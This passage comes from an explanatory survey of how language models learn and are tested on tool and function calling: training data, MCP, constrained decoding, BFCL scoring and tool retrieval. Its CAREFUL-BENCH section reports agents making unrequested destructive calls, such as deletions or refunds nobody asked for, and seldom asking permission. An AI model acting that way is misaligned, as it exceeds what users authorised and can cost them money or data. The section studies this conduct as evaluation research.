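| ChatGPT | 54.5% | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| GPT-4 | 60.0% | 71.5% | 67.0% |

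ToolLLaMA did no worse on new tools than on familiar ones. The three sets of requests may differ in difficulty, so it helps to compare ToolLLaMA with ChatGPT, which had no special training on these tools. ToolLLaMA was slightly ahead of ChatGPT on familiar tools, behind on new tools in a known category, and slightly ahead on tools in new categories. These results show no consistent sign that ToolLLaMA depended on tools it had seen. ChatGPT also judged whether each attempt succeeded, and agreed with human judges 87.1% of the time.

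The tree search contributed a lot to these scores. Over all six test sets, including those with several tools, ToolLLaMA completed 66.7% of the requests with the search and 29.0% with plain ReAct. But two other LLaMA models fine-tuned for general conversation completed none with either method, so ordinary instruction tuning was not enough.

ToolLLaMA also did well on Gorilla's own test, although it had not trained on any of those APIs. When both models received the right page of documentation, ToolLLaMA scored 88.8% on Hugging Face APIs, compared with 89.3% for the version of Gorilla that had trained with documentation. ToolLLaMA was about six or seven points behind on the other two collections.

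### Making the examples harder and more realistic

Real functions are a better starting point for training data than invented ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta's researchers searched a large collection of public source code for function calls and their definitions. They removed functions that had no description or could not run, then had Llama 3 write a request for each remaining call. The data included parallel calls and nested calls, in which the result of one function is an argument of another. The researchers then tested the model on tools it had not seen in training.

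Data Phoenix's *Nexusflow raises $10.6 M, plans to build AI-powered cybersecurity interface* describes how the startup Nexusflow made training data for NexusRaven, a model with 13 billion weights that specialises in function calling. One open model wrote descriptions of existing code, and another wrote out how to derive the value of each argument. Nexusflow then added a list of similar functions to every example as distractors, because a model can't learn to choose between functions from examples that offer only one.

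*NexusRaven* reports that its model, trained without any data from GPT-4, matched GPT-3.5 when given only descriptions of the functions. Avoiding GPT-4 data mattered to companies because providers of closed models often restrict using their output to train competitors. With retrieved examples in the prompt, NexusRaven did significantly better than GPT-4. A second version had a success rate 7% higher than GPT-4's on complex calls to functions it had not been trained on, according to AIM's *NexusRaven Outperforms GPT-4 for Zero-shot Function Calling*. These results do not isolate the effect of the distractors.

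A model can also learn to call tools too often. To discourage this in Llama 3, Meta's researchers added training examples in which the system prompt made tools available but the answers to simple maths and trivia questions did not use them. To teach the model to use its built-in search engine, Python interpreter and mathematics service, they had earlier versions of it write requests, calls and answers. They removed about 30% of these examples because the calls would not run or the format was wrong.

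Running a call can catch a nonexistent function or a missing argument, but a call that runs may still do the wrong thing. For harder cases, the researchers had human annotators compare two possible messages at each step of a conversation, or correct one if both were bad. Judging each step separately let the researchers reward a good call even if the final answer was poor.

Working backwards has a weakness of its own. If a model turns a list of calls into a request, the request tends to spell out every step. Real customers don't do this. The woman with the broken kettle asked for her money back, not for the assistant to look up her order first. Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments*, deliberately leave some calls out of the request:

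1. A model writes a sequence of calls in which some use the results of others, and software removes any that have no connection to the main sequence.
2. The software randomly selects some of the calls that others depend on, and the model writes a request that doesn't mention them.
3. The model tries to work out the calls from the request alone. If its answer is not consistent with the original calls, the researchers discard the example.

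They also replaced function names with random strings so that the model had to rely on the descriptions. Training on 5,000 examples raised the score of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights from 9.3% to 35.5% on the multi-turn part of a standard function-calling benchmark. In an experiment with 2,000 examples, the full method scored 28.5%. The score was 25.4% without the check in the third step, 24.5% when requests mentioned every call, and 23.8% without examples of errors and unclear requests.

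The model's improvement carried over to only part of the customer-service test τ-bench, where its score rose from 6.1% to 14.7% on retail tasks but fell from 26.0% to 23.0% on airline tasks.

### Simulated customers and simulated tools

A customer-service conversation depends on what the customer says next and on how earlier function calls changed the database. Researchers can't easily collect thousands of such conversations with real customers and real payments, so they have language models simulate the customers and payments too.

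Crouse and colleagues describe APIGen-MT, a method from 2025, as having two phases. First, models write and review a plan for each task, including the correct actions. Then a simulated customer and an agent turn the plan into a full conversation. Models trained this way did very well on the same function-calling benchmark, but their training data also included other agent data that the developers did not release, so outsiders cannot tell how much the simulation contributed.

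Moonshot AI used simulation on a larger scale for Kimi K2. It collected more than 3,000 real tools from public code repositories and had models invent over 20,000 more, in areas from financial trading to robot control. It combined the tools with different system prompts to make thousands of agents, and wrote tasks for each with explicit criteria for success.

To produce a trajectory, a model plays a user with a particular personality and style, and the agent tries to help. Another program simulates the tools and keeps track of their state, so that in a simulated shop, for example, an order shows up as refunded after a refund. It also varies its results at random, so that the agent meets partial failures as well as successes. A language model judges each trajectory against the criteria, and only the successful ones become training data. The process produced tens of thousands of examples.

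A simulated tool can behave in ways the real one would not. For programming tasks, where this matters most, the researchers ran real code in sandboxes and used the results of software tests.

*Kimi K2* says that this data significantly improved tool use but does not report its effect separately. The finished model scored 66.1% on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, compared with 48.8% for DeepSeek-V3, another large open model. That lead reflects all of Kimi K2's training, including reinforcement learning, so it is only indirect evidence that the simulated data helped.

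### Why training ignores the tools' results

A trajectory mixes text from the model with text from tools. Lambert notes that developers typically mask the tool results during training, which means leaving them out of the loss. For a trajectory with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the loss becomes

$$L = -\frac{1}{\sum_t m_t} \sum_{t=1}^{n} m_t \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the model should learn to write token $t$ and 0 if the token came from a tool.

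Before get_order returns its result, nothing in the context determines that the kettle arrived on 20 November. Training on this date would teach the model to guess delivery dates. The model would also learn that an order record follows every lookup, so it might write its own record instead of stopping to wait for the real one. Results are often much longer than calls, so without the mask they could also account for most of the loss.

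The masked tokens stay in the context, so the model can still read them. The question "I can refund the kettle to your credit card. Shall I go ahead?" counts toward the loss, and the model can predict it well only by using the payment method in the result. The model therefore learns to use results without being trained to invent them.

### The Model Context Protocol

Function calling let developers declare tools to a model, but they still had to write the code connecting each application to each service. With five applications and 20 services, that could mean 100 separate connections. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for these connections. If everyone follows it, each application and each service needs only one implementation, for a total of 25.

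In MCP, a service runs a server, and the harness contains a client that talks to it. A server can offer three kinds of things: tools that the model can call, resources such as files that it can read, and prompts, which are ready-made templates for messages or workflows. The client can ask the server which tools it has, and the server answers with a name, a description and a schema for each. To run a tool, the client sends a request in JSON-RPC 2.0, a general format in which one program asks another to carry out a procedure. For the shop, it would look like this:

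```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_order",
            "arguments": {"order_id": "#W1042"}}}
```

The model writes a call in the format of its own chat template, and the harness translates it into this message. MCP therefore standardises how applications find and run tools, but not the tokens a model uses to call them. Two models with different templates can use the same server. The standard also helped produce training data, since the 3,000 real tools Moonshot AI collected were MCP tools.

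MCP does not make a tool's description accurate or its output trustworthy. OpenAI's warning about untrusted output matters more when users can connect servers from anyone. Connecting many servers also fills the context window with tool declarations. One remedy is to search for relevant tools first. Qin and colleagues trained a small model to pick five APIs for each request from more than 16,000. ToolLLaMA completed 67.3% of requests with those five and 66.7% with the APIs ChatGPT had been given to write the request, partly because the search sometimes found better alternatives.

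### Calls written as program code

A call can be written as Python code instead of a JSON object. Nexusflow's *NexusRaven 13B* shows a prompt that declares each function as the first line of a Python definition with a description underneath, and the model answers with a line of Python that a program can run. Nexusflow's *NexusRaven-13B*, the page for the second version, reports that the model can also write nested and parallel calls. Llama 3's tool calls also run in a Python interpreter. CodeAct, a 2024 method, has the agent write whole programs as its actions, with loops, conditions and variables.

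The difference in cost is easiest to see when a task involves a lot of data. Suppose that a shop employee asks which of 20 orders customers can still return. With JSON calls, the model writes 20 lookups, and all 20 records enter its context. At 100 tokens per record, that is 2,000 tokens. With code, the model could write:

```python
for order_id in order_ids:
    order = get_order(order_id)
    if (today - order.delivered_on).days <= 30:
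        print(order_id)
```

The records stay in the interpreter, and only the order numbers that meet the condition enter the context. The program saves almost nothing for a single lookup.

Code can also prevent some mistakes. When one JSON call needs the result of another, the model has to copy the value from its context, and wrong arguments were a common cause of failure in the τ-bench conversations. In a program, a variable carries the value over exactly.

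But the model writes the program before it has seen the results. If get_order returns an error for one order, the program above may stop halfway or, with careless error handling, skip the order without reporting the error. With separate JSON calls, the model reads each result before it chooses the next step. Whichever format the shop uses, the model needs to pause between looking up an order and refunding it so that the customer has a chance to agree.

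## Forcing output to fit a schema (from 2023)

A program that expects JSON cannot use a call with a missing bracket, and training alone does not rule out such mistakes. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, one of the first models with function calling, scored less than 40% on a test of following complex schemas, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024). Constrained decoding prevents these errors by changing how software picks the next token, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

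### Masking invalid tokens

Before the model starts to write, software compiles the schema into rules that it can check character by character. It then repeats four steps:

1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
2. The software finds the tokens that could still lead to valid output, given the text so far.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero. This is called masking.
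4. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and picks a token.

If $s$ is the text so far and $m_s(v)$ is 1 for a permitted token $v$ and 0 for any other, the new probability of $v$ is

$$q(v \mid s) = \frac{m_s(v)\; p_\theta(v \mid s)}{\sum_{u} m_s(u)\; p_\theta(u \mid s)}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the shop's assistant is about to write the arguments of a refund_order call. The schema requires an object, which begins with a brace. With invented probabilities, the first step looks like this:

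| Token | Model's probability | Permitted? | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{"` | 60% | Yes | 60 / 75 = 80% |
| `{` | 15% | Yes | 15 / 75 = 20% |
| `Sure` | 20% | No | 0% |
| `[` | 5% | No | 0% |

If the software picks `{"`, an argument name has to follow. The model might assign a probability of 90% to `order`, 4% to `item` and 6% to `customer`. The tool has no argument that begins with "customer", so if the schema forbids extra arguments, the mask removes that token and `order` rises to 96%.

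### Finding the permitted tokens quickly

The second step is the slow one because the simplest method checks every token in the vocabulary each time the model writes one, and even GPT-2's vocabulary had 50,257 tokens. Willard and Louf (2023) showed how to do most of this checking in advance in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, and released the method in an open-source library called Outlines.

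Willard and Louf turn the format into a finite automaton, a fixed set of states in which each character leads from one state to the next. The text may end only in certain states, called accepting states. A token is permitted if its characters lead to a state from which an accepting state can still be reached. Their example uses a pattern for decimal numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, every token except "A" is permitted. After ".2", only "42" and "1" are permitted, because a number can't have two decimal points. Outlines lists the permitted tokens for every state before generation begins. At each step it looks up the list for the current state, which takes about the same time however large the vocabulary is.

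Token boundaries don't necessarily match the boundaries between a grammar's symbols. When a model writes a Python function called foo, one token may be "oo(", which finishes the name and opens the parenthesis. In a refund call, the token `"],` can end an item's identifier, close the list of items and introduce the next argument. Software that allowed only one symbol at a time would wrongly block it. The software that computes the mask, which developers call the engine, therefore has to follow each token across several symbols, often starting in the middle of one.

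This becomes harder with nested structures. JSON allows lists inside lists to any depth, but a finite automaton has a fixed number of states, so it can't track an unlimited number of open brackets. Engines for such formats use a context-free grammar, whose rules can refer to themselves, and a stack that records every structure still open. Since the stack can grow without limit, no engine can prepare a list of allowed tokens for every possible stack.

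Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *XGrammar*, found that the engine rarely needs to check the whole stack to decide whether a token is valid. Inside a list of numbers, the token "7" is valid whatever surrounds the list, so the engine can approve it in advance. But "]]" is valid only if the list is inside another list, so the engine has to check the stack. With Llama 3.1 and a grammar for JSON, only 1,134 of about 128,000 tokens needed this check, and analyzing what can follow each rule reduced these to 120. Together with other improvements, this cut the time to compute a mask from 66 milliseconds to 0.018. XGrammar also computes the mask on the CPU while the GPU runs the model. In one test, the total time per token rose only from 6.2 to 6.3 milliseconds.

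Forcing output to fit a schema is harder with agents because the required structure can change from one request to the next. *XGrammar-2* (2026) describes an engine designed to handle such changes.

### How far the guarantee reaches

In August 2024, OpenAI added constrained decoding to its interface as Structured Outputs. Developers turn it on for a function by setting `strict` to true. On the test where the older GPT-4 had scored below 40%, training alone brought a new version of GPT-4o to 93%, and adding constrained decoding raised that to 100%. OpenAI noted that output could still be invalid if the model refused a request or reached its length limit, and that at launch the guarantee did not cover parallel calls. The first request with a new schema could also take up to a minute while the schema was compiled.

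OpenAI supported only part of JSON Schema, and other engines have gaps too. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) collected nearly 10,000 schemas from real software and used most of them to test six engines. The table shows results for function-calling schemas and for large schemas with 100 to 500 fields. An engine "accepts" a schema if it processes the schema without an error.

| Engine | Function calls: valid output | Large schemas: accepted | Large schemas: valid output |
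|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 61% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 9% | 9% |

OpenAI's engine rejected most of the large schemas but always produced valid output for those it accepted. XGrammar accepted more of them but enforced them less fully. On a separate test suite with 45 categories of schema features, it allowed invalid output in 38, compared with one for Guidance. Outlines often timed out. OpenAI's figures come from its own model and the others from a small version of Llama 3.2, so they are not directly comparable. For a schema as simple as refund_order's, any of these engines would probably do.

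Constrained decoding can even save time. On the function-calling schemas, a version of Llama 3.1 took 15.4 milliseconds per token without constraints and about 30 with Outlines or llama.cpp, but only 6.4 with Guidance. Where the schema allows only one continuation, Guidance can insert the text without running the model. For example, it can complete an argument's name once the model has written `{"order`. The project that develops Guidance also hosts the benchmark, so the comparison is not independent, though the code and data are public.

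### Valid calls that are wrong

A mask cannot catch a wrong value that fits the schema, as when the assistant refunds the mug although the kettle was broken:

```json
{"order_id": "#W1042", "item_ids": ["M2"],
 "pay_to": "original_payment"}
```

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) scores validity and correctness separately. This call would pass the validity check and score two out of three on value accuracy, the share of values that exactly match the correct answer. But the one wrong value would lead the shop to pay $12 for an intact mug and nothing for the kettle.

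Masking can also hide a misunderstanding. If the customer asks for the money by bank transfer, the model might give 70% to `bank` as the value of pay_to, 20% to `original` and 10% to `gift`. The schema doesn't allow bank transfers, so the mask leaves `original` with 67% and `gift` with 33%. Either way, the shop pays the customer by a method she didn't ask for. Without the mask, the harness would have rejected the call, and the model could have read the error and explained the options to her.

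A tighter schema prevents some of these mistakes. After get_order returns, the harness could make K7 and M2 the only permitted items. This would keep the model from inventing an identifier, though it could still wrongly pick the mug.

### Do strict formats harm reasoning?

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that models reason worse when they must answer in a fixed format. GPT-3.5 solved 76.0% of the GSM8K maths problems in ordinary text and 74.7% when told to use JSON with any structure, but only 49.3% when the prompt prescribed a schema. Nearly all its JSON could be parsed, so formatting errors do not explain the drop. They are a more likely explanation for Claude 3 Haiku's fall from 86.5% to 23.4%, because 60% of its JSON answers to these problems had parsing errors.

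When asked to join the last letters of several names, GPT-3.5 in JSON mode always wrote its answer before its reasoning, so it lost the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting. Required formats did less harm, and sometimes helped, when the model only had to choose from a list. Gemini 1.5 Flash chose among 49 medical diagnoses more accurately in JSON mode, perhaps because the format limited it to the permitted answers.

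Kurt, writing for .txt, the company behind Outlines, replied in *Say What You Mean* that the prompts were poorly matched. One JSON prompt for the last-letter task included "You must use the tool" but named no tool and mentioned neither JSON nor a schema. Kurt gave Llama 3 a clear prompt with an example and a reasoning field before the answer. Adding a mask raised accuracy from 73% to 77% on the last-letter task, by one point on GSM8K, and by three points on a task about tracking objects. These gains are small (four points on the last-letter task is six questions), but they contradict the claim of a large loss. Geng and colleagues later ran the same three tasks with four engines and found that accuracy was never lower with a mask than without one.

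In the last-letter comparison, however, Kurt asked for JSON both times. That measures the effect of the mask, whereas Tam and colleagues had mainly compared JSON with ordinary text. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured both effects in six open models on maths, science and logic problems, using JSON and three other formats:

| Condition | Output in valid format | Correct answers |
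|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | – | 61.5% |
| Prompt asks for a format | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Prompt asks for a format, with mask | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Most of the loss came from asking for a format, and enforcing it with a mask added less than two points. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lost almost nothing. GPT-5.4 nano did well with JSON, but its maths score fell by 59 points when a mask enforced XML. It wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of answers. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training had covered only JSON. They also warn against applying their results to function calling, where the schema helps make the call correct.

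The size of the schema matters too. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave models 100 hard maths problems and a long JSON form with fields for the approach, each step and the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did as well as in ordinary text, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. Much of that drop came from the length limit, which half of Haiku's responses hit. With four times the limit, Haiku scored 84.0%. GPT-4o mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3% without hitting the limit, but scored 53.7% when the prompt asked for the same details in prose, so the JSON itself accounts for about 19 of the 28 points lost. Neither Haiku nor GPT-4o mini lost more than a point with a short form that had one field for reasoning and one for the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven fewer of 133 competition problems with the long form, a difference that could be due to chance.

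These results largely undercut the general claim that strict formats harm reasoning. A simple schema does little or no harm to a capable model's reasoning if the model can reason first, but a long form can do a lot of harm to a weaker model's.

### How masking distorts the choice among valid outputs

The loss from the mask itself arises because the mask checks whether a token can lead to valid output, but not how likely the model is to produce valid output after that token. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) illustrates this with strings of five digits, each 0 or 1. A string that starts with 1 may continue in any way, but one that starts with 0 must continue with zeros, which leaves 17 valid strings. If the model assigns equal probability to all strings, each valid one should have a probability of 1/17. But with the mask, the first digit is still 0 half the time, and the remaining digits must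 then be 0 too. The string 00000 therefore gets a probability of 1/2, and each of the other valid strings gets only 1/32.

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact correction. Let $h(s)$ be the probability that the model, writing freely from the text $s$, would finish with valid output. The next token should then have the probability

$$p(v \mid s, \text{valid}) = p_\theta(v \mid s) \cdot \frac{h(sv)}{h(s)}$$

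In the example, $h$ is 17/32 at the start and 1/16 after a first 0. The correct probability of starting with 0 is therefore $\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1/16}{17/32} = \frac{1}{17}$.

Geng and colleagues describe how a format constraint could produce a wrong number. If a model would otherwise write "89,000" but the format forbids commas, it may put a zero in place of the comma and produce "890000".

Computing $h$ exactly is impractical because it depends on every possible continuation. The model can instead write complete outputs without a mask, and the invalid ones can be discarded. This gives the right distribution but takes many attempts if valid outputs are rare. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) proposes a faster sampling method. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model with the mask on and rewards it for the whole output, so it can learn to avoid tokens that lead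 to bad endings.

Ordinary training on schemas also helps. If a model would almost always write valid output without the mask, $h$ is close to 1 for every likely token and the mask changes little. According to Lambert, production systems in 2026 enforce valid JSON with constrained decoding, and developers of closed models also train some models specifically for strict mode.

### Leaving room to reason

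Scores fall further when the format leaves no room for reasoning before the answer. When Fan made GPT-4o mini answer the maths problems through a function call, with no text before it, its score fell from 60% to 10%. Claude Haiku 4.5, which could write text before its call, scored 88%, about the same as without a tool.

The simplest remedy is to put a reasoning field before the answer in the schema. Lee and colleagues also let models answer in ordinary text and then convert the answer in a second step. Compared with answering directly in the format, this significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and worsened two. Letting the model write a reasoning trace first improved 43 but worsened 11. The second step requires another run of the model, so *CRANE* (2025) combines the two steps in one run. The model reasons freely until it writes an opening marker, and the grammar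 applies only from there to the closing marker.

If the mask covers the whole output, an agent may be unable to call tools. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, noticed in a production system that open models stopped calling tools once the operator also required the final answer to fit a JSON schema. The text that opens a tool call was not valid under that schema, so the mask gave it a probability of zero. In the shop, an assistant with this setting could never call get_order and would have to fill in its report without seeing the order. Li and colleagues restored the calls by leaving the mask off while the model used tools and applying it only to the final answer.

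## Deciding whether to call a tool, and which one (2024 to 2026)

A schema can force a refund call into the right format, but the model still has to decide whether to call refund_order, look up the order first, ask the customer a question or just reply. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, by Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), describes the most widely used test of these choices. Some of the team had also built Gorilla.

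### How BFCL scores a call

A single-turn test in BFCL consists of a request and one or more function declarations. For most of these tests, the scoring program never runs the function. It parses the model's call into an abstract syntax tree, a structure that separates the function's name from each argument and its value, and compares the parts with a list of permitted answers. This works for thousands of functions, including ones that would be slow or expensive to run. As NVIDIA's *BFCL Evaluations* shows, the permitted answers are in files separate from the questions. For a request to refund the kettle, an entry could look like this:

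```json
{"refund_order": {
   "order_id": ["#W1042", "W1042"],
   "item_ids": [["K7"]],
   "pay_to": ["original_payment"]}}
```

Each argument has a list of acceptable values, so the order number passes with or without the # sign. The *BFCL Practical Guide* (2026), an AI-written page that warns of possible errors, gives the rules in order. The function's name must match, every required argument must be present, every argument supplied must appear in the schema, and each value must have the right type and match a permitted answer. According to *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026), the comparison ignores argument order, spacing and formatting, and accepts default values. The mistaken refund of the mug fits the schema but would fail this comparison.

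BFCL also includes requests that none of the available functions can fulfil, which a model passes only if it makes no call. The study of speech models shows why this category is necessary, because one system called the only available function for all 240 of these requests and scored zero.

### From single calls to agents

The project's software page, Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, lists what each version added:

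| Version | New tests |
|---|---|
| V1 | Single calls, choosing one function from several, and several calls at once |
| V2 | "Live" functions and requests contributed by companies and open-source users |
| V3 | Conversations with several turns and steps |
| V4 | Web search, memory, and sensitivity to the format of the prompt |

*Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) points out that in the original single-turn tests, no call needs the result of another. V3 was therefore a larger change than V2. According to *LoopTool* (2025), 1,000 of V3's 4,951 tests were conversations. In these, the scoring program runs the calls on simulated services and compares their state after each turn with the expected state, much as τ-bench does with its database.

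V4, from July 2025, gives 40% of the overall score to web search and memory, 30% to conversations, and 10% each to the original single-turn tests, the live tests, and requests that no function fits. The scores below come from LLM Reference's *BFCL*, a tracker that copied them from the official leaderboard as updated on 12 April 2026. All six models date from 2025.

| Model | Overall | Original single-turn | Live single-turn | No suitable function | Conversations | Web search | Memory |
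|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 72.4% | 87.6% | 80.9% | 85.0% | 68.0% | 77.5% | 55.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (reasoning) | 69.6% | 88.3% | 78.5% | 79.4% | 58.9% | 82.5% | 54.0% |
| o3 | 63.1% | 81.9% | 73.2% | 84.0% | 62.3% | 50.5% | 51.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 59.1% | 81.6% | 78.7% | 87.3% | 50.6% | 66.5% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.9% | 81.9% | 70.4% | 79.4% | 28.1% | 75.5% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.7% | 88.8% | 82.0% | 76.4% | 47.9% | 21.5% | 26.7% |

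GLM-4.6 ranked fourth on the leaderboard. Its web search and memory scores average 66.6%, so its weighted overall score is 0.4 × 66.6 + 0.3 × 68.0 + 0.1 × (87.6 + 80.9 + 85.0), or 72.4%.

Qwen3-32B has the lowest overall score in the table but the highest scores on both kinds of single-turn test. The ability to write one correct call no longer distinguishes these models. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) also notes that a model can score near the maximum on the original tests and still fail in conversations.

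The newer V4 figures on the tracker come from the models' developers. They include 62.4% for Sarvam-105B, 61.4% for Aleph Alpha's Kolibri-1, 60.8% for LLaDA2.2-flash and 56.5% for Nanbeige4.1-3B. The developers used different settings, so a difference of a few points between one of these figures and a score on the board means little. Sarvam excluded three tests and allowed up to 20 steps per turn, while LLaDA2.2-flash ran inside the Claude Code harness.

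### When a function or an argument is missing

A customer may ask for something that no tool can do, or forget to give the order number. When2Call, a 2025 benchmark by Ross and colleagues, tests whether a model calls a tool, asks for missing information or declines, but it has no simulated service that a wrong call could affect. BFCL's conversations do have simulated services. In one category, a function the model needs is missing until a later turn, and in another, the user leaves out a required argument at first. The model should make no call until it has the missing function or argument.

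*CAREFUL-BENCH* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) examined the program that scores these conversations. A turn passes if the model leaves the services in the same visible state as a set of reference calls would, and has obtained every result those calls return. The program doesn't penalize extra calls, so a model that deletes a file and recreates it gets the same score as one that left it alone. The simulated user is a script that never answers questions, so a model that asks for permission first fails any turn whose reference solution contains a call.

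That matters because 322 of the 734 turns in the basic category include a destructive call, such as deleting a file or placing an order, and none of the reference solutions includes asking the user first. An assistant that followed rule 4 of the shop's refund policy would score badly on these turns. So a low score on conversations can partly reflect a habit of asking questions. It is unknown whether this helps explain GPT-5.2's score of 28.1%, because Kovalenko and Redchych did not test that model.

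To measure what BFCL leaves out, they ran each of the 128 functions in BFCL's simulators and compared the state of the service before and after. Two people and two language models then judged which of the functions that changed something are destructive, meaning they delete or overwrite data, affect other people, move money or act in the physical world. The final list had 24 functions. The researchers also added a stricter score. To pass, a conversation must meet BFCL's check, contain no destructive calls beyond those in the reference solution, and not repeat a change such as a payment.

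| Model | BFCL conversations | Stricter score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 70.1% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 64.9% | 59.1% |
| xLAM-2-3B | 58.1% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49.1% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 36.1% |

Llama-xLAM-2-8B, a small model specialised in function calling, led on BFCL's score but fell behind Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the stricter score. It made 48 unrequested destructive calls in the 200 basic conversations and 104 in the 200 with a missing function. When a function was missing, models often called a destructive one instead. For example, the shop's assistant might have no tool for sending a new kettle and issue a refund the customer hadn't asked for. Hammer2.1-7B made 152 unrequested destructive calls when an argument was missing, and its replies contained no questions in any category.

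Kovalenko and Redchych then changed the simulated user so that it answered questions. Claude Haiku 5.5's score rose from 49.1% to 53.5%. It passed 29 of the 101 conversations in which it received an answer, up from 11 of the same conversations before the change. None of the other models improved by a statistically clear margin. Some rarely asked questions, and others asked but did not act on the reply. The simulated user answered "yes" to Qwen3-8B 38 times, but the model made the permitted destructive call after only 11 of those answers.

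Haiku's questions were mostly requests for missing details. It got a "yes" before only 3.8% of its destructive calls, and the other models did so before at most 1.4%. These figures are weak evidence about how an agent with a written policy would behave, because the models had no instruction to ask for permission and the users had usually requested the action explicitly. But they do show that the models don't ask for confirmation by default, so an operator who wants it has to require it.

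The Model Context Protocol lets developers label a tool as destructive or read-only. Kovalenko and Redchych added such labels to every function description, but none of the eight models they tested this way changed measurably. Unrequested destructive calls fell slightly for three models and rose for five. An instruction to use the labels might have helped, but the researchers did not try one.

### Choosing among many tools

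An agent connected to several company systems may have hundreds of tools. BFCL's single-turn tests give little information about this situation because requests in the sample used in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had about four candidate functions on average.

At 150 tokens per declaration, 200 tools take up 30,000 tokens of context on every pass. Many harnesses therefore retrieve only a few declarations when needed:

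1. In advance, a small model called a text encoder converts each tool's description into a vector $d_i$.
2. When a request arrives, the encoder converts it into a vector $q$.
3. The harness computes the cosine similarity between $q$ and every $d_i$, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

$$\cos(q, d_i) = \frac{q \cdot d_i}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d_i \rVert}$$

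4. It puts the declarations of the $k$ most similar tools into the context.

The model can succeed only if the right tool is among those $k$ and the model then picks it. A larger $k$ makes the right tool more likely to be included but adds more tools that the model could confuse with it. In the ToolLLM experiments, this kind of search did not lower the success rate.

Similar tools are harder to tell apart. Wu and colleagues used 995 requests from MetaTool, a benchmark in which each request comes with ten similar candidate tools. Retrieving the tool whose description best matched the request gave the right one only 67% of the time. Comparing the request with example requests for each tool instead raised this to 75%. Tools might therefore be easier to find if their descriptions included a few typical requests.

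Giving the model all ten candidates didn't solve the problem either. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B each chose correctly 71% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 75%, no better than the encoder with example requests. Shuffling the ten tools also changed the answer to about one request in six for Gemma and Qwen and one in eight for Llama, whereas repeating the same order changed at most 11 of the 995 answers. Larger models may well choose more reliably than these small ones, but a list of hundreds of tools is also more likely to include two that are alike.

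Searching only once, before the task begins, can also miss tools that the task needs but the request doesn't resemble. For example, "I want my money back for the broken kettle" resembles the description of refund_order but not that of get_order, which the assistant needs first. A harness can instead give the model a search tool for finding other tools, so that it can write a new query whenever it finds that it needs one. This requires an extra pass, and the model has to detect that a tool is missing. The ToolLLM result is not a test of this arrangement, because the search took place before the agent started.

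### A direction that turns calling on or off

Researchers have also looked inside models for the decision to call a tool. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) mainly studied Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off. In this mode, the first output token shows whether the model has started a tool call.

An agent's prompt contains hundreds of tokens that could affect the choice. The researchers found that changing one verb was enough. They gave the model a tool for writing files and a programming task, with prompts such as these:

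```
Write the function body in solve.py based on the definition below.
Discuss the function body in solve.py based on the definition below.
```

Gong and colleagues collected 500 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt whose verb asks for action and one whose verb asks for analysis. They used five verbs of each kind and kept only pairs where Qwen3-8B called the tool after the action prompt and replied in text after the analysis prompt. They used 300 pairs to study the mechanism behind this difference and 200 to test it.

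They first copied the model's internal vector at the last token of the prompt from an action prompt into the matching analysis prompt, one layer at a time. At layer 24 of 36, this made the model call the tool on every test prompt. They then averaged the difference between the two vectors over the 300 pairs:

$$\mu_\Delta = \frac{1}{300} \sum_{i=1}^{300} \big( h(x_i^{\text{action}}) - h(x_i^{\text{analysis}}) \big)$$

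Here $h(x)$ is the vector at layer 24 for the prompt $x$. Like a function vector, $\mu_\Delta$ is a single average that researchers can add to a model's internal state. Adding it to the 200 analysis prompts raised the call rate from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it from the action prompts lowered the rate from 100% to 0%. The same direction worked perfectly on requests for web search, database queries and email after the researchers adjusted its length for each kind. Random vectors of the same length changed nothing in those tests.

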